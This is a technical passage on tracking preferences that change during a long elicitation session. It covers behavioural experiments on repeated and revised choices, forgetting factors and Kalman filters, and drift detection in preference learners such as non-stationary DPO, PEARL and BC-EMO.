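These surveys are a limited guide to a long elicitation session because they usually ask each person far fewer questions than the laboratory experiments do. They also tend not to repeat questions, so researchers have to infer noise from a model of utility instead of measuring it from repeated answers.

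### Choices that become steadier without improving

In the first experiment of *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) analysed the answers of 155 people who each chose between the gambles in 50 pairs, seeing every pair four times and getting no feedback about results. Each gamble had three possible outcomes, ranging from losing £1 to winning £5, and the computer played one chosen gamble for real money at the end.

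The experiment mainly tested whether people reverse their choices because the questions come in a different order each time. It had four blocks, each a complete pass through the questions, with two blocks in one order and two in another. Matching the order made no detectable difference. On average, two answers to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time, and more often when the gambles were further apart in expected value.

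Answers became steadier with repetition. The odds that answers in neighbouring blocks matched rose by about 12 percent with each step later in the session, or a little under 2 percentage points at the average rate of agreement. Fatigue should have made answers less steady. Most of the gain came after the first block, as expected if people were learning the task.

Agreement also fell as the distance between blocks grew. Each additional block of distance lowered the odds of a match by about 16 percent, after controlling for which blocks were compared.

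Practice alone would not cause that fall in agreement. Suppose a person picks their preferred gamble 80 percent of the time in block 1, 85 percent in block 2 and 90 percent in block 4. With a fixed preference and independent errors, blocks 1 and 2 would agree 71 percent of the time, and blocks 1 and 4 would agree 74 percent of the time. Reducing noise in the later block increases its agreement with the first, however far apart they are. The fall therefore suggests that preferences changed while the answers became steadier.

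In their second, longer experiment, Spicer and colleagues analysed 28 people who answered 75 questions (72 of which counted in the results) four times on each of three days in one week. Agreement averaged 76.0 percent. It again rose with experience and fell with the distance between blocks, but both effects were smaller per block than in the first experiment. Agreement between neighbouring blocks rose by roughly 5 points over the week, though not perfectly steadily.

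Two blocks from different days agreed at least as often as the number of blocks between them would predict. If preferences had drifted with time, the nights between sessions should have lowered agreement more than the minutes between blocks. The change seems to have depended more on how many questions people had answered than on how much time had passed. But blocks from different days were also further apart in the sequence, and with so few people the analysis may not have separated the two influences well.

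The gambles people picked make it harder to describe this as learning to choose well. In the first experiment, with each block, people became 1.7 points less likely to pick the gamble with the higher expected value and 2.2 points more likely to pick the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. In the second experiment, choices came no closer to maximizing expected value, and people increasingly picked the gamble whose worst outcome was better.

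This doesn't mean that people chose worse, since someone who dislikes risk can reasonably give up some expected value for safety. Spicer and colleagues therefore also tested expected utility, which allows for attitudes to risk, and found no reliable change in how well it predicted choices. That test could easily miss a change, because they estimated one attitude to risk for each person from all the blocks together. If someone became more cautious halfway through, that one estimate would fit both halves imperfectly.

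Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have switched to simple rules to save effort, or may have preferred those rules all along and become better at applying them. Both explanations predict fewer reversals, although the first resembles fatigue and the second resembles discovery. A learner that gave the late answers more weight would predict the next answer well in either case, but it might design the bus network around a shortcut that the official adopted to get through the questions.

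### Asking people to reconsider

Researchers can also show people their conflicting answers and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, most of them students. They studied six axioms, which are rules for rational choice in standard theory. The official broke the consistency axiom, under which anyone who chooses A over B should choose A again when the same question comes up.

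The researchers first showed people each rule as a diagram and asked whether they wanted it applied on their behalf or would rather choose for themselves. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries selected to provoke violations of the rules. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, and they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. One decision from the whole experiment determined their payment, and the original choices remained eligible even if participants had revised them.

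About 85 percent of people endorsed any given axiom, but endorsing one did not make them less likely to violate it. Across 468 violations, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left the conflict in place in 37 percent. For the consistency axiom, they made their answers match in 79 percent of 52 cases, left the conflict in place in 13 percent and never dropped the axiom.

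Few people seem to want to defend giving two different answers to the same question. Camerer's students, by contrast, hardly ever changed a choice when he simply offered them the chance. Seeing the conflict seems to make people more willing to change a choice, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Benjamin, Fontana and Miles Kimball obtained a similar result without presenting any axioms to participants. They showed 596 Cornell students conflicts among their answers to hypothetical questions about retirement investments. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms the researchers tested.

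### Why a revision may not reveal a mistake

People may change an answer because they now see it as a mistake or because they don't want to look inconsistent to a researcher. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure the second motive by including the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of consistency, for example, someone who chose A over B before would now choose B. Only about 10 percent of people endorsed each opposite rule. In the 124 cases where people's choices broke an opposite rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time.

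The 20 percent figure suggests that some people adjust their answers to whatever rule is on the screen. It is well below the 47 percent for the real axioms, so this pressure probably does not explain most of the revisions. But people who endorse an absurd rule may have misunderstood it, and they are a poor guide to how others respond to pressure.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People revised their choices to fit the real axiom significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires that someone who picks A from three options also picks it when one of the others is removed. They confirmed the result for independence in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effect was smaller.

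Consistency was not one of the two, but the comparison was almost bound to be inconclusive because only 5 percent of people endorsed the opposite rule. That left seven violations to compare with the 52 for the real axiom. In three of those seven cases, people changed their choices to fit the opposite rule. The 79 percent figure may therefore reflect a sincere wish to correct errors, but the experiment can't show how much of it comes from pressure.

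Fatigue also affected the revisions. People left 31 percent of conflicts alone at their first chance to revise and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1 and people therefore faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent. Someone who leaves a late conflict alone may only want to finish.

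An online experiment with 500 people, which focused on a more complicated axiom, suggests that some of them deferred to the rule. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the rule in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people might also use a rule to settle difficult choices. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Someone close to indifferent could sincerely revise an answer even if the first one wasn't a clear mistake.

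Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to reduce the pressure. They left out the opposite rules, which may make the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants". They also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule, so being asked to reconsider no longer implied that they had been inconsistent.

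They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if the person kept the violation and ended up rejecting the axiom. About 70 percent of the violations that fell clearly into one group were intentional.

That figure does not apply directly to the official's reversal. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries to give people a reason to violate the axioms, such as avoiding regret if the rejected lottery paid more. Their "consistency" axiom is also different, as it requires people to treat two lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities alike, even when the prizes are assigned differently to the numbers the computer might draw. Anticipated regret may give someone a reason to break that rule, but it gives the official no obvious reason to answer an identical question differently.

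Even a sincere revision may not reveal why the answers differed. Suppose the official chose plan A at question 4 and plan B at question 19, then changes the first answer to B when the software shows both. The first answer may have been a slip, but learning or drift since question 4 could also explain the revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the conflict, so their definition covers all three cases. If the official instead changes the second answer to A, the most likely explanation is a slip at question 19, unless seeing the two plans again has changed the official's mind once more.

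## Following a moving utility with forgetting factors

Learning and drift both make the official's recent answers a better guide than the early ones, so a learner needs a rule for giving old answers less weight. The simplest rule uses a forgetting factor, λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. Each time a new answer arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of every past answer by λ.

### Weighting answers by age

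Without forgetting, a learner that uses the logistic choice rule looks for the coefficients that make all the answers together most probable. It does this by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the answers' probabilities. With forgetting, each term in the sum gets a weight:

score = Σ λ^k × ln(P_k), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

P_k is the probability, under the coefficients, of the answer from k questions ago. The newest answer has weight 1. At λ = 0.9, the answer before it has weight 0.9, and an answer from ten questions ago has weight 0.35. At λ = 1, all answers have equal weight.

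The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.9, the learner therefore uses the equivalent of at most 10 full-weight answers, however long the session runs. If the official's preference changes suddenly after a long history, the m answers since the change make up a share 1 − λ^m of the total weight. At λ = 0.9, that share first exceeds one half with the seventh new answer.

A learner could store every answer and refit the coefficients after each question. A cheaper approximation stores only the current coefficients, b, and a matrix, H, which records how much evidence supports them. For each question, x lists what each coefficient is multiplied by in the utility difference. For A-or-B, x is (10, −8), because A saves 10 million euros and costs passengers 8 minutes. The update has four steps:

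1. Predict the probability p that the official picks the first plan, using the current b.
2. Record the answer y as 1 for the first plan or 0 for the second.
3. Shrink the old evidence and add the new: H becomes λH + p(1 − p)xxᵀ.
4. Move the coefficients towards the answer: b becomes b + H⁻¹x(y − p).

The coefficients move further when the answer was surprising (y − p is large) and when the learner has little evidence about them (H is small). H needs a positive starting value and should never shrink far below it, because some set of coefficients often fits ten or so answers perfectly, and the best-fitting coefficients then grow without limit.

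If the software asked only the A-or-B question, the learner could keep a running share of "A" answers. At λ = 0.9, the new share is 0.9 times the old share, plus 0.1 if the latest answer was "A". Starting from a share of 0.73, four "B" answers in a row would lower it to 0.48 and switch the recommendation to B.

### Comparison with a sliding window

A sliding window gives the last W answers full weight and ignores the rest. A window of 19 answers averages out noise as well as a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9 does. The window is longer than the forgetting factor's total weight of 10 because the many old answers with small weights still help to cancel errors.

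The average age of the evidence is also the same, at 9 questions. If the official's weight on cost fell steadily by 0.002 per question from 0.5, the plans would tie after about 28 questions, and either method would detect the tie about 9 questions late.

Seven questions after a sudden change in preference, the new answers have 52 percent of the weight under the forgetting factor but only 37 percent in the window. After 19 questions, the window contains no outdated answers, while they still have 14 percent of the weight under the forgetting factor. The window's estimate can also jump when an odd answer drops out, even if the latest answer matched the learner's prediction exactly.

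### The price of following change

A small λ makes the learner respond quickly to both real changes and noise. The table shows both effects for a learner that repeatedly asks the A-or-B question, has a long history of answers, and recommends whichever plan has the larger discounted share. The noise scale is 1. In the last column, the official's weight on time rises suddenly from 0.5 to 0.6.

| λ | Total weight | Wrong recommendations if nothing changes | New answers needed after the change |
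|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | about 7% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 2% | 8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 0.1% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | almost none | 80 |

The last column gives the number of answers until the expected share for A falls below half. At λ = 0.5, the newest answer outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the learner repeats the official's latest choice. A learner that counts all answers equally has no fixed delay. It would need about 61 new answers if the change came after 50 old ones.

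A single λ also discards evidence that nothing has contradicted. Suppose the official judges plans on noise as well as cost and time. If the software spends 30 questions on plans that are equally noisy, its evidence about the official's view of noise shrinks to 4 percent of what it was, even though nothing suggests that this view has changed.

### The link to the Kalman filter

A state-space model gives a reason for choosing one λ over another. In this kind of model, a hidden quantity moves over time and each observation measures it with error. Suppose the hidden quantity takes a random step with variance q between questions, and each measurement of it has an error with variance r. The Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating such a quantity. It keeps an estimate and the variance of that estimate's error, P:

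1. The hidden quantity may have moved since the last question, so P rises to P + q.
2. The gain is K = (P + q)/(P + q + r), which is the share of the uncertainty that comes from the estimate and not from the measurement.
3. The estimate moves by K times the difference between the measurement and the estimate.
4. The measurement reduces the error variance to (1 − K)(P + q), which equals Kr.

After enough questions, the growth in step 1 and the reduction in step 4 balance, and K stops changing. Putting P = Kr into the formula for the gain and rearranging gives:

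K² = (q/r)(1 − K)

In this steady state, the new estimate is (1 − K) times the old estimate plus K times the measurement. Each earlier measurement loses a fraction K of its weight at every question, just as it would with a forgetting factor of λ = 1 − K. If q/r is 0.01, so that a typical step is a tenth the size of a typical measurement error, K is 0.095 and λ is about 0.905.

For slow drift, K is close to the square root of q/r. Making the drift variance 100 times smaller, so that q/r = 0.0001, raises λ to 0.990 and makes the learner's memory roughly ten times longer. A noisier decision maker also calls for a longer memory, because K depends only on q/r. It is harder to tell whether q and r can be estimated separately from the answers.

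The result is exact when the steps and the measurement errors are normally distributed. It is only an approximation for choices, because an answer of "A" or "B" doesn't measure the utility difference directly, and how much information it gives depends on how close the plans are. On the scale of θ times the utility difference, an answer is roughly equivalent to a measurement with error variance 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the official picks A. This variance is 4 when the plans tie and about 11 when the official picks one of them 90 percent of the time. The best gain therefore changes from question to question, even if the drift is steady.

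Dividing the uncertainty in several coefficients by the same λ at every step also assumes that the coefficients with the most uncertain estimates drift the most, which there is no general reason to expect.

### Dynamic Bradley-Terry models

Statisticians have studied changing preferences mostly through sports results. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each team i a positive score πi and sets the probability that team i beats team j at πi/(πi + πj). This is equivalent to the logistic choice rule, with πi = exp(θui). A dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the scores change over time.

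According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied a state-space dynamic Bradley-Terry model to sports in 1994. *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments* (Cattelan, Varin and Firth, 2013) models a team's home and away abilities using exponentially weighted moving averages of its past results, so recent matches count most.

*Tracking Football Team Strengths with a Bayesian Kalman Model* describes a filter whose updates depend on how surprising a result was and how uncertain the teams' strengths were beforehand. An upset hardly changes the ratings of two teams whose strengths were already well known. The model also pulls each team's strength back towards a long-term level between matches. Birnbaum's rule for a changing cost weight behaves similarly, whereas a plain random walk has no such pull and can move arbitrarily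 far from where it started.

Other methods assume only that change is smooth. Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, estimate the scores at a given moment from comparisons made at nearby times. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) seeks guarantees that hold even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. Such methods suit a record of past matches, which has results from both before and after the moment of interest, whereas a learner in the middle of a session has only the earlier answers.

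The assumptions also fit a tournament better than an elicitation session in other ways. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) assumes that results are independent and that the comparisons of each pair are spread evenly over the whole period. Elicitation software usually stops asking about plans that look poor, so it would have no recent evidence if the official began to like one of them. The basic model also has a separate score for every option. With 30 bus plans, the software would have to track 29 quantities, since only the ratios between scores matter, while a weighted sum of cost and time has just two coefficients.

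### Letting each weight move at its own speed

PsyTrack estimates how fast each weight moves, so the user does not have to set a single rate for all of them. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, developed it for mice, rats and people who repeatedly chose between two responses to sights or sounds. It uses the logistic rule, and after each trial every weight takes a random step:

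next weight = current weight + step, where the step has standard deviation σ

Each weight has its own σ (sigma), and a weight with σ = 0 never changes. For the official, the weight on time could drift while the weight on cost stayed fixed, so old answers would remain good evidence about the cost weight.

PsyTrack estimates several weights at every trial from only one two-way choice per trial, which is possible only because the model links the weights on neighbouring trials. It first finds the values of σ that make the observed choices most probable, averaging over all the paths the weights might have taken. If σ is too small, the paths cannot follow real changes, and if it is too large, the model spreads its probability over many paths that would have produced different choices. With σ fixed, PsyTrack then finds the most probable path for each weight.

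In a simulation with four weights and 5,000 trials, PsyTrack recovered the weights' paths and step sizes well. It can also include weights for a habit of choosing one side and for the previous choice, so it can fit drift and serial dependence together. Early in training, the previous trial strongly influenced the rats' choices. People doing a version of the same task showed no such influence, which agrees with Wilcox's result for lottery choices.

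PsyTrack's weights, like the official's cost and time coefficients, reflect both priorities and noise. In the mouse experiments, the weights on the left and right images grew as the animals learned the task.

PsyTrack handles sudden changes badly because it assumes that weights change in small steps. It turns a jump into a slope, with a larger σ giving a steeper slope. The slope can also begin before the jump, because PsyTrack uses later trials to estimate earlier weights. One mouse seemed to anticipate changes in which side was more often correct, but Roy and colleagues attribute most of this to smoothing. A fitted path therefore can't reliably show exactly when the official changed their mind.

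Researchers typically fit PsyTrack to far more data than an elicitation session produces. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning and reduces the influence of acoustic evidence on choice* fitted it to 94,871 trials from 449 sessions (about 211 per session), with one model for each animal's whole training record. Because neighbouring points on a smoothed path are so similar, the paper's statistical tests used one summary value per animal. For the same reason, a graph of the official's weights over 100 questions does not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence.

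### Choosing λ by prediction

A learner can choose λ by testing how well each candidate value predicts the next answer. For each value, it goes through the session in order, predicts each answer from the earlier ones alone, then updates on that answer. It adds up −ln(probability given to the actual answer) and keeps the λ with the lowest total. A confident wrong prediction adds much more to the total than an unsure one. Giving the actual answer a probability of 5 percent adds 3.0, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 50 percent.

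The order of the trials matters when choosing λ. Roy and colleagues tested PsyTrack by leaving out a tenth of the trials at a time and predicting them from the rest. This is a reasonable check on a fitted path, but it generally lets the model use later trials to predict earlier ones. A λ chosen this way could look better than it would in a live session.

One session offers very little data for choosing λ. Suppose the official's preference never changes and the software asks A-or-B 50 times. By a rough calculation, λ = 0.9 would still predict better than λ = 1 by luck in about three sessions out of ten. Reducing that to one session in twenty would take about 270 answers per session. If the preference does change once, the session contains only one example of the change that λ is supposed to handle.

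It is therefore usually safer to choose λ from many earlier sessions with other people and keep it fixed, or to let it vary only within a narrow range. But the official may be noisier or more changeable than those people were. The learner must also decide whether to measure an answer's age in questions or in minutes. Experiments by Spicer and colleagues give some support for counting questions.

### Discounted training of language models

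The same exponential weights appear in Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, which adapts a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and normally counts every pair equally. The adapted method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the contribution of each pair by λ raised to the pair's age in time steps. (The paper writes the forgetting factor as γ.)

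The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which here means how much expected reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for present preferences. The guarantee requires a known limit, B, on how far the true parameters move in total over T time steps. For d parameters, it sets:

λ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

With two parameters (d = 2), 100 steps and a total movement of B = 0.5, λ would be 0.95. The regret is then roughly proportional to d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. If the total movement stays the same, halving the regret takes 16 times as many pairs.

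The bound shrinks with more data only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. If preferences keep moving at a constant rate, B grows along with n, so more data does not help. The Kalman filter has a similar limit, since its error variance settles at Kr and stays there however many answers arrive. The bound also assumes a simplified form of language model and enough varied data at each time step.

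Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 pairs at each of 100 time steps. The true parameters stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually for 33, then stayed fixed again. Discounting and a sliding window both beat ordinary DPO and reached similar accuracy, but discounting took fewer training steps. Any λ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy, possibly because there was so much recent data. Even at λ = 0.5, the weights added up to 40 pairs, nearly all from after the drift. At the same λ, the weights in an elicitation session with one answer per step would add up to only 2 answers.

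The tests on the language model Llama 2 used simulated preference changes. In one, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 percent for standard methods. In others, the source of the preferences switched suddenly from one automatic scoring model to another. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and changed most of the answers. When preferences didn't change, it did no worse than ordinary DPO.

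These results don't show that a learner could choose λ well by itself. In the tests that switched from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones, the formula for λ used the time of the switch, which a live learner would not know. Forgetting also did little harm because there was so much data. With 10,000 pairs spread over 100 steps, λ = 0.95 still leaves a total weight of about 2,000 pairs.

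### Updating from ratings

PREFER and PEARL, both from 2026, learn during use and from ratings instead of choices. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarizes product reviews to suit a user's interests. It represents those interests as weights, summing to 1, on aspects of a product. PREFER raises the weights of the aspects a summary emphasized when the summary is rated better than usual, and lowers them when it is rated worse than usual.

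PREFER has no forgetting factor. Its learning rate falls over time, in proportion to 1/√(1 + ct) for some constant c, so each new rating moves the weights less than a similar rating did earlier. The effect of old ratings doesn't decay on its own, so new ratings have to cancel it out. Every aspect has a minimum weight, which limits how much there is to cancel. This design is better suited to a user whose preferences are settling down than to one whose preferences keep changing.

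PREFER also has a regret guarantee, but its average regret vanishes only if the preferences' total movement grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the number of ratings, essentially the same condition as for non-stationary DPO. Roy, Capponi and Goyal note that even a vanishing regret bound would not show that the system had recovered the user's true preferences.

They simulated one drift, in which a user's interest moved steadily from one aspect to another and then stayed there. A version that chose review sentences partly at random followed the change after a delay. A version that always chose the sentences with the best estimated score recovered less well, probably because it seldom showed the newly important aspect and so got little feedback about it. The official's software could get stuck in the same way if it only compared plans that suited the old weights, and a forgetting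 factor couldn't make up for the missing comparisons.

PEARL, by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, is designed to forget only outdated evidence. Like the matrix H above, it records how much evidence it has about different features of a response. It also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, PEARL raises its uncertainty about the features of that response and leaves its uncertainty about other features unchanged.

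If only s of d directions have changed, discounting all of them adds about d/s times as much total uncertainty as discounting only those s, to restore the same amount where it is needed. For PEARL, which works with 128 features, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy estimate that selective discounting reduces the added uncertainty roughly 25-fold when five features change. For the official's two coefficients, the reduction would be twofold at most.

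Even without drift, however, errors often exceed the recent average. PEARL added uncertainty in about 40 percent of interactions. Suppose it correctly gave the official a 73 percent chance of picking A. An "A" answer would then produce an error of 0.27 and a "B" answer an error of 0.73. The running average would always fall between the two, so every "B" would count as a surprise. PEARL used ratings on a continuous scale, and its designers leave two-way answers to future work.

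To simulate a sudden change, the main test inverted the ratings of some of its 1,500 users. With half the users inverted, PEARL's average score was 0.641, compared with 0.616 for a version without selective forgetting. Discounting all the evidence by a factor of 0.999 per interaction made almost no difference (0.614), and a factor of 0.99 lowered the score to 0.581. The best sliding window scored 0.560, but it covered 1,000 interactions in a population of 1,500 users, or less than one per user on average, so this result is not a fair guide to how a window would work in one person's session.

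PEARL achieved these scores after ten passes through the same interactions. After a single pass, which is closer to an elicitation session, it had no significant lead over a method that always picked the response it predicted to be best. It trailed that method when a quarter of users had changed, and led it by 4.7 points when three quarters had. In a simulation where preferences changed more gradually, over three passes, and then stayed fixed, selective forgetting added only 0.2 points by the end.

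| System | Feedback | Simulated drift | Did the tests vary answer noise separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary DPO | Choices between two responses | Gradual and sudden | No, they varied how many preferences changed |
| PREFER | Ratings of summaries | One steady shift between two aspects | No |
| PEARL | Ratings of responses | Sudden inversion, and a gradual shift that stopped | No, the small simulation kept noise fixed at 0.05 |

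The last column matters because the best λ depends on drift relative to noise. These tests show that some forgetting helps after a large change, but not how much a learner should forget when the person's answers are also very noisy, which is when a changed preference is hard to tell from a slip.

### Changes that no learner can follow

Some changes are impossible to follow with any forgetting rule. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies a problem in which a learner repeatedly offers two options, sees which one wins, and tries to offer options close to the current best.

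Their example has three options, which could be a cheap bus plan, a compromise and a fast plan. A coin toss before every question decides which of two moods the official is in. The official always picks the cheap plan over the fast one in one mood, and the fast plan over the cheap one in the other. In both moods, the compromise is almost tied with each of the other plans.

Recommending the compromise would always be nearly as good as recommending the best plan. But the learner sees each plan win half the time against each of the others, so it cannot tell from the answers alone which plan is the compromise. Suk and Agarwal prove that, in the worst case, any learner's total regret is at least an eighth of the number of questions. The regret for each question is the amount by which the current best option's chance of beating an offered option exceeds one half, averaged over the two options offered.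 Since this is at most one half per question, the bound is a quarter of the maximum possible regret.

The example works because the preference changes as fast as the answers arrive and because the choice probabilities follow an unusual pattern. The cheap plan almost ties with the compromise, and the compromise almost ties with the fast plan, yet the choice between cheap and fast is certain. The stochastic triangle inequality rules this out. It requires that the best option's lead over the worst, measured in choice probability, be no larger than the sum of the best option's lead over the middle one and the middle option's lead over the worst. A companion condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires that the best option's lead over the worst be at least as large as either of those two leads.

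When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm can follow preferences without knowing in advance how often they will change. Its regret depends only on the number of significant shifts, which are those that leave no option safe to keep recommending. The logistic choice rule with a fixed noise scale satisfies both conditions, so a learner that can rely on it avoids the worst case. Real choices sometimes violate the conditions, as in Birnbaum's example of the trips to Paris and Rome, which breaks the triangle inequality. But the traveller's preference for the extra dollar doesn't reverse at every question, so an ordinary decision maker is unlikely to be as hard to follow as the one in the proof.

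The positive result also guarantees little in short sessions. For K options, T questions and L significant shifts, the regret bound is a constant times (ln T)³ × √(K(L + 1)T). With three plans, 200 questions and no significant shifts, the bound is about 3,600 times the constant, while the largest possible regret is 100. Unless the constant is very small, the bound becomes informative only over far more questions than one person would answer.

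## Detecting a change and deciding which answers to keep

A forgetting factor discards evidence throughout a session, even if the official's preference never changes. The alternative is to keep every answer at full weight until the model starts to predict badly, and only then decide what to do with the old answers. Campigotto applied this idea to interactive multi-objective optimization in 2010.

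### How BC-EMO learns while it searches

Campigotto started from Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO), a genetic algorithm by Roberto Battiti and Andrea Passerini. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them to make new ones, and keeps the better ones. In the bus example, each candidate would be a complete plan.

Campigotto's test evolved a population of 100 candidates over 2,000 generations. The program searched without preferences for the first 200 generations. Then, every 100 generations, it picked the 5 or 10 candidates that its current model rated highest, and the decision maker ranked them. The program split each ranking, or batch, into pairs and fitted a utility function to them with a support vector machine, which tolerates some contradictions. The fitted utility helped decide which candidates survived.

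When a preference changes, the old answers distort the model, and the population is still clustered around plans that suited the old preference.

### An alarm based on prediction accuracy

Campigotto's extension checks for drift each time a new batch arrives:

1. The program predicts the new answers with its current model and compares the accuracy with the model's earlier accuracy.
2. If accuracy has fallen by more than 0.1, the program declares a drift and multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 1 minus the fall.
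3. If accuracy has fallen by 0.5 or more, the program discards the earlier answers altogether.
4. After any alarm, it replaces the population with random candidates and uses the new batch alone to choose the form of the utility function.
5. If the refitted model's accuracy is still below 0.5, the program drops the model and the earlier answers, and searches without preferences until the next batch.

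If the model predicts 90 percent of the pairs correctly in one batch and 60 percent in the next, earlier answers keep 70 percent of their weight. A later fall of 20 percentage points would reduce that to 56 percent. The rule jumps at a fall of 50 points, where earlier answers go from keeping about half their weight to keeping none.

Campigotto tested the extension on a standard problem with two objectives, whose best solutions lie in several separate regions. The simulated decision maker used five value functions in turn, each giving the first objective more importance than the previous one did. The function changed at generations 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, so the middle three each lasted for three batches. Each error in the table is the median, over 500 runs, of the percentage distance between the program's solution and the one it found when it knew the true value function.

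| Version | Answers it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BC-EMO | All | Grew after every change except the first, and exceeded 35% after the last |
| Latest batch only | The newest 5 or 10 ranked solutions | Above 30% between generations 900 and 1,200, then close to zero soon after 1,400 |
| Drift detection, 10 solutions per batch | All, with less weight on old ones after an alarm | Mostly within 10%, apart from a peak at generation 900, and under 1% by generation 1,100 |

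The version with drift detection clearly did best, but it was also the only one that restarted its population, so the comparison does not show that detecting drift caused the improvement. Campigotto attributes the unmodified version's failure to a population trapped around the solutions that suited the first two value functions, and the latest-batch version kept its old population too. A program that restarted its search every few batches without detecting drift might have done nearly as well.

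### How often noise sets off the alarm

Suppose the official's preferences never change, the model predicts each answer correctly 80 percent of the time, and each batch has ten independent answers. A fall in accuracy of more than 0.1 then means at least two fewer correct predictions than in the previous batch. Two consecutive batches have the same number correct 22 percent of the time, so the second is worse 39 percent of the time. It is worse by exactly one answer 19 percent of the time, which leaves false alarms in 20 percent of comparisons.

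A session of ten batches makes nine such comparisons and would produce 1.8 false alarms on average. About 60 percent of these alarms would involve a fall of exactly 0.2, which leaves old answers with 80 percent of their weight, and only 3 percent would discard all the old answers. But every false alarm also restarts the search, which may bring back plans that the official has already rejected.

The calculation treats the answers as independent, but BC-EMO's pairs come from a ranking. If someone puts the best of five solutions last by mistake, four of the ten pairs are wrong. For purely random rankings, the accuracy on the ten pairs from five solutions varies as much as it would for six independent answers, and the accuracy on the 45 pairs from ten solutions varies as much as it would for about 16. False alarms should therefore be more common than the calculation suggests with five solutions,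 and less common with ten.

The estimate of the earlier accuracy may also be less noisy than one from a single batch. In Campigotto's text it comes from the previous batch, but the pseudocode estimates it by cross-validation, training the model on some answers and testing it on the others. If the earlier accuracy were known to be exactly 80 percent, a false alarm would require six or fewer correct predictions out of ten, which happens 12 percent of the time.

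A further simplification is that accuracy stays at 80 percent while preferences are fixed. As the search closes in on good plans, the plans it shows become more alike and differ less in utility. Under the logistic choice rule with a noise scale of 1, even a perfect model predicts 95 percent of answers when the plans differ by 3 units of utility, but only 73 percent when they differ by 1. That fall of 0.22 would usually set off the alarm even without any drift. A safer rule would compare the number of wrong predictions with the number expected under the model, given how close the plans were in utility.

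### Larger batches and cumulative tests

Larger batches average out more of the noise. With 20 independent answers in each batch, the false alarm rate per comparison falls from 20 percent to about 16 percent, and with 50 to about 8 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes about 80 answers per batch, which is more than many sessions contain.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test updates its score after every answer, without waiting for a batch. Suppose it is meant to detect a fall in the learner's prediction accuracy from 80 to 50 percent. A wrong prediction is 2.5 times as likely after the fall as before it, and a correct one is 0.625 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, a wrong prediction is about twice as strong evidence for the fall as a correct one is against it, so the test can add 2 points for each wrong prediction and subtract 1 for each correct one, never letting the score drop below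 zero. It signals a change when the score reaches a chosen level.

| Rule | Average number of answers between false alarms | Answers needed to notice a fall to 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10, fall above 0.1 | about 50 | 10, but it misses 23% of such changes |
| Batches of 80, fall above 0.1 | about 1,700 | 80 |
| Cumulative test, alarm at 5 points | 58 | 8 on average |
| Cumulative test, alarm at 8 points | 254 | 14 on average |
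| Cumulative test, alarm at 12 points | about 1,650 | 22 on average |

The batch figures assume that the change comes exactly between two batches. If a batch rule misses a change, it may never detect it, because the next comparison uses two batches from after the change. It can also miss gradual drift that lowers accuracy by only 0.05 per batch. The cumulative test keeps adding up evidence in both cases.

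Small changes take much longer to detect. With the alarm set at 8 points, detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent takes about 55 answers. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022), which studies learners that repeatedly offer two options, also finds that small changes hinder one of its detectors.

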